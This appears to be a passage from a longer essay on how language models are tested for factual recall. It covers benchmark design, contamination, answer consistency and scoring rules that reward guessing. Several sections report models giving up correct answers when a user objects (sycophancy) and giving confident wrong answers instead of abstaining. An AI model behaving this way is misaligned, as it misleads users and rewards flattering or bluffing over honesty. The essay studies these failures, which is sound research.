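People who write a question with the answer in mind tend to put in hints. Lee and colleagues cite a TriviaQA question about what L. Frank Baum, "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz", called his home in Hollywood (Ozcot). On TriviaQA and SQuAD, ordinary keyword search was good enough to find the evidence. On three sets of questions from people who didn't know the answers, including Natural Questions, a search method that learned from examples beat keyword search by 6 to 19 percentage points. A team that tested only on trivia could easily have concluded that the new method wasn't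 worth the trouble.

### Closed-book scores, 2020

The next step was to remove the documents. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this task "closed-book question answering". They further trained T5, a Google language model, on questions and answers from each set, then tested it on new questions without documents. T5's TriviaQA score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to 50.1% with 11 billion.

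Roberts and colleagues wrote that these tasks mainly measure "trivia"-style knowledge, and that their model made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure. They also checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that the marking program had counted as wrong, and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Another 20 were right but worded differently from the answer key, 20 were right but missing from the key, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without more context, such as when the question was asked.

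OpenAI's GPT-3 made trivia scores a routine part of presenting a new model. It needed no extra training on the question sets, only instructions and sometimes a few worked examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that it scored 14.6% on Natural Questions without examples and 29.9% with several. On TriviaQA, it scored 68.0% with a single example, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher. Scores on these sets rose smoothly with model size, which the GPT-3 paper tentatively attributed to larger models absorbing more knowledge. DeepMind then used the same two sets to measure how much factual knowledge Gopher had stored.

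Trivia sets appealed to laboratories because a program could mark any new model's answers to thousands of questions and produce a score to compare with those of older models. Unlike *Jeopardy!*, these tests did not penalize wrong answers. Some of the gains in scores may also have come from test questions that resembled the training text. Researchers still use these sets for small models, as in *NanoKnow* (2026), but by 2024 they were too easy to separate the leading models.

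### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's replacement, SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno).

OpenAI asked paid "AI trainers" to write questions with one indisputable answer that would never change. A question had to specify "which city" or "which company", because "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered correctly with either "Chicago" or the name of a law firm. The writer had to link to a page that supported the answer. The writer also saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to start again if none of them was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently. OpenAI kept the question only if the two trainers' answers matched and their sources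 came from at least two websites.

As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the data had problems, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that contradicted each other.

SimpleQA does record abstention. A language model compares each response with the key and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the key counts as incorrect even if it hedges. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and declined 35.0%. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave about 9 more right answers than Claude, but also about 25 more wrong ones.

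To combine the grades into one number, Wei and colleagues used an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision:

F = 2 × accuracy × precision / (accuracy + precision)

A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%, about the same as a model that gets only 19% of all questions right but is right on 80% of those it answers. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0%, less than half the gap in their accuracy. The paper notes that the F-score can still reward guessing, and suggests subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer as an alternative.

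SimpleQA therefore restored some of what the closed-book tests had lost, but it has no unanswerable questions, so it doesn't test whether a model detects a flawed question.

OpenAI's choice of questions also makes models look worse than they would on ordinary ones. GPT-4o's 60.8% error rate comes from questions about obscure facts that at least one OpenAI model had already answered incorrectly, so it does not mean that GPT-4o got most factual questions wrong in everyday use.

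Wei and colleagues stated that SimpleQA covers only short questions with a single verifiable answer, and left open whether a model that does well on these also gets its facts right in long responses. Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) partly answered this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They asked 16 models the same factual questions, both alone and as part of a more complex request, and found systematic differences. A model could give Einstein's date of birth when asked directly but fail to give the same date when writing about his life.

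### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

SimpleQA caught on quickly. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) applied the format to Chinese within weeks and tested more than 40 models. But the original had more problems than the 3% estimate suggested. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a Google project, found 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded. About a third of all answers were dates. Haas and colleagues cut the set down in stages:

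| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 |

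They also corrected some answers in the key and added acceptable ranges for many numerical answers. For example, one question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the key gives 8,282. The old grader marked 8,333 as wrong, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Under the new instructions, a response that lists several possible answers without settling on one counts as not attempted.

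The step for ambiguous questions and conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%. That isn't directly comparable with the 3% figure, because by that stage Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Good models will seem to fail when the answer key is wrong, so this selection probably raised the share of faulty questions.

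All this work barely changed the top score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 55.1% on the original test and 55.6% on the new version. Its score rose to 58.4% after the corrections, then fell when the team removed the easiest questions to leave more room for improvement. Scores on such a test thus depend partly on how hard the testers make it. Comparisons between models changed somewhat more. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, perhaps because it had helped select the hard questions, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9.

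### Why search pushes the scores up

Haas and colleagues ran these tests without tools. They report that models perform nearly perfectly with tools such as search, and they recommend using the benchmark only to measure what models remember.

The way the questions were written explains most of this. When OpenAI collected the SimpleQA questions, web pages supported every answer, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326. Because each question must have only one correct answer, it usually contains names and dates that work very well as search terms. *NanoKnow* reports that nanochat, a series of small language models, answered much more accurately when given a passage containing the answer. The relative gain was larger for the smaller models, which had memorised less.

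A near-perfect score with search is good evidence that a system can find a page that states the answer and read it correctly. It is much weaker evidence of how the system handles questions that sources disagree on or that no page answers, because SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified tried to remove such questions.

### What laboratories report in 2026

Laboratories still report results on closed-book tests in 2026, but several no longer lead with accuracy. *Thomson* (2026), an August report on a model of the same name, uses the F-score for SimpleQA Verified so that abstaining is "neither free nor fatal".

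Anthropic uses a net score, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party web version of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists three tests that the model takes without search: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience (from the firm Artificial Analysis) and an internal set called 100Q-Hard. On the internal set, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, so it got the remaining 27.0% wrong, for a net score of about 33.

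The choice of measure can determine whether a new model looks better than the old one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy rose, but its net score fell slightly.

Google has kept more of its focus on accuracy. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the FACTS benchmarks in December 2025, it focused on Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8% and noted that no model reached 70%. The overall score combines a closed-book test with tests of search, images and supplied documents. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the closed-book test was drawn from questions that reflected the interests of many users, and included only those that were hard for models and could be answered from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had filtered Natural Questions in much the same way.

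A model can rank very differently on two measures within the same test. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for how often it declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

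## Does a right answer show that a model knows the fact?

Most of these tests ask each question once and count the model as knowing the fact if it answers correctly. But we usually expect a person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia to give the same answer again tomorrow, or when a friend rewords the question or looks doubtful.

A right answer is also supposed to be evidence that the model knows facts it wasn't asked about. A SimpleQA score matters because the benchmark's few thousand questions stand in for many others, and they can't do that if the model was trained on them.

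### Questions the model has already seen

In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked for overlap between the training and test sets of TriviaQA, WebQuestions and the shorter version of Natural Questions. The last two are built from search-engine queries. No test question exactly matched a training question, but the questions were split at random, so near-duplicates could end up in both sets.

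Annotators took 1,000 questions from each test set and compared them with training questions that had similar answers. Between 28% and 34% had a duplicate in the training set. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". An even larger share of test questions, 58% to 72%, had an answer that also appeared in the training set.

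Lewis and colleagues then split up the scores of several systems. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, closed-book | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
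| Fusion-in-Decoder, with search | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |

The copying program can't answer anything that isn't in its list, yet it scored slightly higher than BART, a neural network trained on the same questions. T5 got 37% right overall, but only about 9% when neither the question nor the answer was a repeat. The system with search scored much higher on those questions.

The last column probably overstates the effect of memorising. Countries and famous people are often the answer to several questions, so the questions left over have rarer answers. Memorising a quiz answer is a good way to learn a fact, but it makes 37% a bad estimate of how T5 would do on new questions.

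Developers no longer need to train a model on each quiz before testing it, so the worry now is that test questions have slipped into the text that models learn from. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for this in four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. One, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced a typo from a coding test.

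ERNIE recited 85% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, while the other three models recited none of it. When the researchers gave no credit for recited questions, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. This correction is harsh because ERNIE might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them.

The result for trivia was much more reassuring, since none of the four models recited more than 0.3% of TriviaQA. But these figures are minimums, because the study counted only complete, word-for-word copies. Paraphrases can raise scores too. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that paraphrased questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, got into the data for one stage of training the German-English model Soofi S. The developers tracked the model's scores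 throughout that stage and noticed nothing wrong, because the slow rise looked like real improvement. They learned of the problem only after outsiders inspected the data.

It isn't obvious what should count as cheating on closed-book trivia, because a model can recall who won an award only if its training text contained the winner's name. The test is meant to reward a model that learned the name from an encyclopedia page. Learning it from a copy of the test is contamination, but the model would give the same answer.

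### Famous facts and obscure ones

Even a model that has never seen the test will recall some facts much more reliably than others. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Models of the time mostly recalled facts about popular subjects, and GPT-3 davinci-003 got most of the questions about obscure ones wrong. Supplying relevant text helped a lot, so the researchers built a system that used a subject's popularity to decide when to look things up.

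Page views measure what people read, which probably tracks how often a fact appears in a model's training text, but not exactly. The models tested are also old. Recall of obscure facts has clearly improved since, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4o on SimpleQA suggests, but that lead doesn't show how large the gap between famous and obscure facts is now.

When a model answers questions about famous subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones, its trivia score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose it gets 90% of questions about famous subjects right and 30% of those about obscure ones. On a quiz where 80% of the questions are about famous subjects, it scores 78%. For a local historian whose questions are 80% obscure, the same model would be right only 42% of the time. Its correct answer about Napoleon gives the historian little reason to trust its answer about a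 village mayor. However, the historian can often guess which subjects are obscure and check those answers first.

### Asking again, and asking differently

The most recent large study of consistency, Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original prompt and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

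The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When a model had to get every prompt in a family right on every try, the five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, scores on these last two measures differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so a weak model that can get nearly every prompt right once may still be very unreliable.

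A drop from about 97% to 86% is smaller than chance would produce. Each family has four prompts, and four tries at each makes 16 replies. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each reply right, independently of the rest, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The top models managed about 86%, so their mistakes were probably concentrated in a few families that they often got wrong, while they answered most of the others safely every time.

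Google started each family of prompts in the exam from one that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the results understate how reliable models are on easy tasks. The exam also mostly doesn't test stored facts. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, and Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. So although the exam is good evidence that a single try overstates reliability, it is only weak evidence that a model's memory for facts is unstable.

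*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that a model's answers to actual trivia were more stable than one might expect, at least within a conversation. Tran put 200 TriviaQA questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which got 119 right. When asked to answer again, and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong, the model kept 114 of those 119 answers. It kept 107 when the follow-up just said "Again, briefly".

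The model also corrected none of its 81 wrong answers when first asked again, and only three after repeated requests up to the tenth turn of the conversation. A test that asked each question twice would have found the model consistent on nearly all 200 questions, even though it got 81 of them wrong.

Checking consistency is therefore a much better way to expose ignorance than to prove knowledge. If a model gives two incompatible answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. If its most common answer appears on 70% of tries, it can't be right more than 70% of the time. But a model that gives the same answer on every try could be right every time or wrong every time. Agreement rules out a lucky guess that changes from one try to the next, but not a misconception the model picked up in training.

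People are inconsistent too, which is a reasonable objection to requiring perfect consistency from models. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave matching answers to reworded questions about their values around 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models tested always did. Opinions may well be less stable than memories of facts, so we can't conclude that models are more consistent than people on trivia. But we don't normally decide that someone never knew a name because they once couldn't recall it. Most of the passers-by who heard about Kate, the panicking examinee in the first section, said she knew the date even though she felt she was guessing.

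An occasional wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. But this doesn't help a user much, because they normally ask once, in their own words, and the reply may also vary with the day they ask. They need to know how often a reply like the one they got is right.

### When the user disagrees

The model was steady when Tran asked it to repeat its answers, but far less so when Tran replied "I think that's wrong" without giving a reason or an alternative. It abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected only 12 of its 81 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. When the user named an answer, the model mostly went along with it. It abandoned 77 right answers when Tran named a specific wrong answer without saying the model was wrong, and corrected 65 of the 81 wrong ones when Tran challenged it and named the right answer.

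Results varied widely among other small models. When Tran combined a challenge with a wrong answer, Llama-3-8B lost 56 right answers on the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30, and Phi-4 lost 8.

Larger models also differ a lot in how often they abandon right answers when challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four leading models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and then told them, "You are wrong!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 right answers, GPT-5.2 abandoned 30, and Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 14. Newer models have since replaced all three.

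Counting only the right answers that a model drops is a bit unfair, because a challenge can also lead it to fix a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for when the gains outweigh the losses. Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of its right answers that it then drops, and r the share of its wrong answers that it then corrects. The change in accuracy is

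(1 − a) × r − a × k

which is positive only if a is below r / (r + k). Lee tested small open models on multiple-choice questions, with the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had room for a long reply (up to 1,024 tokens), it dropped 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. The break-even accuracy is then 76%. The model started at 66%, so the challenge helped, raising its accuracy by 5.7 points. When Lee cut the replies off at 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its mistakes and its accuracy fell slightly.

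For Tran's trivia questions, the same formula gives a break-even accuracy of about 20%, far below the model's actual 59.5%. The two studies used different models and wordings, but the kind of question probably matters too. Given more time to reason, a model can work through a science problem again and compare the options, but it is much less likely to produce a name it never learned.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that leading models differ in how they respond when a user disagrees with them. In arithmetic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to switch answers without showing any new working, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish these two behaviours.

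Their study also shows that a model that answers consistently can still change its answer when a user disagrees. They first collected 21 answers from each model to each moral question. Even where all 21 of Claude Sonnet 5's answers agreed, it switched about 17 percentage points more often when the user gave a contrary opinion than in an otherwise identical conversation without the opinion.

(An apology doesn't count as switching. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that a model may tell the user they are right and say sorry while leaving its original claim in place. Users could easily mistake this for a correction.)

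How far a model should give way to an objection depends on what the user knows. A quizmaster has the answer, so their objection is strong evidence of a mistake, and changing the answer is sensible. Someone who asks to learn the answer may object only because the reply contradicts a false belief they hold. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested this case with questions based on online searches. When the user stated a false belief, all three models sometimes gave a wrong answer that matched it, including on questions they had answered correctly before. The user then comes away more confident in their original mistake.

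## Why does counting right answers reward guessing?

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that doesn't know an answer can abstain, which scores zero, or guess, which scores one if the guess is right and zero if it is wrong. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it sometimes scores better. On average, a guess with a probability c of being right earns

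c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c

points, which is above zero unless the guess has no chance at all.

This holds however small c is, and whether or not the model can estimate it. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses September 10, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a tester asked about 3,650 strangers, this model would get about 10 birthdays right and 3,640 wrong, and it would rank above a model that said "I don't know" every time.

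### Penalties and thresholds

The usual fix is to take off points for wrong answers. If each wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns on average

c − (1 − c) × L

which is positive only when c is above the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

In *Jeopardy!*, the penalty L is 1, so the threshold is 50%. A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Someone who wants answers only when they are 99% likely to be right would need a penalty of 99.

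Systems A and B from the first section show how much the penalty matters. Out of 100 questions, A got 60 right and 40 wrong, while B got 55 right, got 10 wrong, and declined 35.

| Penalty for each wrong answer | Threshold | System A | System B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 25 | 0 |

The two systems tie at a penalty of one sixth of a point (a threshold of one in seven), because A's 5 extra right answers come with 30 extra wrong ones. At a penalty of 3, A scores lower than a system that never answers.

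Testers can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only when c is above t. With t at 0.75, B gets 81.25 points, a system that always abstains gets 75, and A gets 60, which is the same order as with a penalty of 3.

Exams for humans have used both methods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, and in the United States, the AMC mathematics contests and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. According to the paper, these exams state the scoring rule in the instructions, so students can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

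The penalty can be mild. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies scoring rules from education to AI models, uses a standard form of negative marking that deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with n options. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point, and a blind guess earns 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 on average. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%, so a student who can rule out just one option should still guess. This penalty removes the advantage of blind guessing, but it doesn't limit students to answers they are confident about.

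### Where the wrong answers come from

All this explains why guessing raises a model's score, but not why the model has a plausible wrong answer to give. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces such answers to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In this later *Nature* paper, the same four researchers (three of them current or former OpenAI employees) prove that a pretrained model should be expected to produce some falsehoods even if everything in that text is true.

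Their main theorem links producing statements to classifying them. Any language model can be used as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. According to the theorem, the share of errors in the model's own output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on a mixture of half valid statements and half plausible errors. Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier is seldom wrong and models seldom misspell words. But if a birthday never appeared in the training text, no pattern reveals it, and the classifier can do no better than chance.

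Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect on arbitrary facts like birthdays. Some birthdays, such as Einstein's, appear many times in the training text, while others appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Each of these would be new to a model trained on the rest of the text, so 20% is a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source would also be new. (This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.) A pretrained model imitates its source, so it gives dates for unfamiliar people about as often as the source does, and nearly all of these dates are wrong. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

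The facts a model gets wrong need not be the ones it has seen once. In the supplement to the paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorises every fact in its training text. Its error rate is still close to the share of facts that appear there once, but all its errors concern facts it has never seen.

The result has important limits. It gives no reason to expect errors about country capitals, which all appear many times in the training data. It also doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, since real ones tend to appear several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models are worse than a database at storing titles. Most importantly, the theorem concerns models fresh from pretraining. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but would be terrible at predicting text. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to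 reduce errors like these, and scoring rules can make a difference at this stage.

### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring of ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its scoring instructions, "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors 5 or 6, so even WildBench may reward bluffing.

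Most of the ten tests cover reasoning, mathematics or programming instead of trivia. One of the leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection that includes tests on which "I don't know" can be the right answer. So the survey is good evidence about the scores that get the most attention, but not about AI tests in general.

SimpleQA records abstentions, but a reader who looks only at accuracy can still be misled. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then told the models that only right answers would count and asked for their best guess.

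| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, o4-mini won on accuracy by 4.6 points while giving more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of a tenth of a point would have reversed the order. (The gap in accuracy was smaller in the figures that OpenAI published in 2025, at 24% to 22%, with 75% and 26% wrong.)

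More surprisingly, the last two rows show that GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead once both models guessed, so the newer model could produce at least as many right answers as the older one. Its accuracy was lower in the ordinary test because it was willing to abstain. Accuracy had therefore ranked the two models wrongly even on recall, which it is supposed to measure well. Few users would accept the 55.9 additional wrong answers per 100 questions that GPT-5-mini gave when guessing for the 5.8 additional right ones.

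### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose that testers write the scoring rule into each question, which they call an open rubric. For instance, a tester can state in the prompt that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, so the model should abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right. The same model can then guess on one test and abstain on another, as students do.

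In February 2026, four leading models of the time, all since replaced, were tested this way on SimpleQA. The net score (right minus wrong) corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not mentioned | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, scoring not mentioned | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
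| Grok 4 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 46 | 7 | 14 |

Stating the rule helped every model's net score, and it helped Grok 4 by 20 points. It also changed the picture on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but only 4 points behind when both had instructions to guess. Most of the original gap seems to have come from how readily the two models guessed. (The researchers used default settings and warn that this wasn't a controlled comparison between models.)

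The experiment mainly tested whether a scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces errors. In this technique, the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the technique reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models; Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who cared about accuracy would have dropped it. With open rubrics, the technique improved the score at every penalty, including zero.

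The improvement at zero is partly a result of the instructions, which rule out abstaining there, so the system picks the better of its two answers instead. Still, a system can switch like this only if it knows how the test is scored, and an open rubric is meant to provide that information.

At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, without the double check, all four models' scores fell below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. In all cases but one, the models abstained more often when the stated threshold went up, but not nearly often enough. With no rule stated, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right and about 28% wrong. At a penalty of 3, it would lose about 84 points per 100 questions for wrong answers, more than the 71 it earned for right ones.

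A more basic objection to open rubrics, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model that abstains well when the prompt states one may still guess when a parent asks about a medicine dose.

### Do models follow the stated threshold?

In other experiments, models responded even less to penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, so a model with that error rate should have abstained whenever it had any real doubt.

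*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that as the penalties rose, models' stated confidence stayed about the same. This is appropriate, because a penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right. But the models also kept answering, and on difficult tests their average scores became negative. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models it tested. Models therefore seem to use their confidence but have trouble comparing it with the threshold.

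Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this step in detail on 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models. They came from three stages in the training of four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA and stated the thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Some of the prompts also contained an extra line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

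| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. A model that follows the rule should abstain at least as often when the threshold is higher, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Without the line, one checkpoint made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, declining some at one threshold but answering them at a stricter one. The models were mostly responding to the wording, but a tester who saw only the jump to 91% could easily have concluded that they were weighing the risk of an error.

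The flat line in the table doesn't quite prove that the models ignored the threshold. A model that gives almost all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain almost every time at all three thresholds. But confidence that low would be far too pessimistic. Moon also asked each model whether its own answer was correct, and adjusted its confidence to match how often such answers had been right. On average, the adjusted confidence was above 50% for 46% of the questions, and the models had answered 71% of these correctly.

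In another test, Moon removed the need to estimate anything by giving the model its own answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold. The model only had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but how often they abstained on ordinary questions still hardly changed with the threshold.

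A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. At a 50% threshold, answering only when the adjusted confidence was high enough beat the "I abstain" line for all 12 checkpoints. However, adjusting the confidence requires questions with known answers that resemble the new questions. When Moon adjusted the confidence on TriviaQA and then used it on PopQA with a 75% threshold, the result was worse than abstaining on every question. Watson's confidence estimates also depended on old clues.

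Moon's results are strong evidence that a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following a rule. They are weaker evidence against open rubrics for leading models, since Moon tested only small and medium-sized ones. Kalai and colleagues' four models mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, while Moon's small models showed no clear increase between the 75% and 90% thresholds on a sample of SimpleQA Verified questions.

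### When penalties leave the ranking unchanged

Penalties for wrong answers also don't always change the ranking of models much. *Check The Scoreboard* compared plain accuracy with six alternative scoring schemes on three multiple-choice tests and 31 models. On ARC, a test of school science, the ranking under negative marking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by accuracy. Rewording the instructions and scoring by accuracy again changed the ranking about as much, with a correlation of 0.93.

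This might look like a serious problem for the case against accuracy, but it is what we should expect when models rarely abstain, as on ARC. Suppose a model answers every question and gets a share a of them right. With a penalty L, its score per question is

a − (1 − a) × L = (1 + L) × a − L

which always rises with a. However large the penalty, models that answer everything therefore rank in the same order as they do by accuracy. A penalty can reorder models only if they differ in how often they abstain, as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini do. So the finding tells us that negative marking adds little on easy multiple-choice questions, where most models answer nearly everything anyway.

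Schemes that ask for something other than a single answer had a bigger effect. When models had to list the options they thought were wrong, the correlation with accuracy on ARC fell to 0.80. Confidence-based marking has the model choose a confidence level along with its answer. Low confidence earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, medium earns 2 or −2, and high earns 3 or −6. If c is the probability of being right, the three levels earn c, 4c − 2 and 9c − 6 points on average, so medium becomes the best choice when c passes 67% and high when it passes 80%. This rewards a model for knowing how sure it should be, though on ARC the ranking was again close to the accuracy ranking, with a correlation of 0.95.

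### Does scoring cause guessing?

Running a benchmark on a finished model doesn't change the model, so in that sense OpenAI is right to concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". But scoring can still shape models if developers use the same rule as the reward in training, or use benchmark scores to decide which models and techniques to keep.

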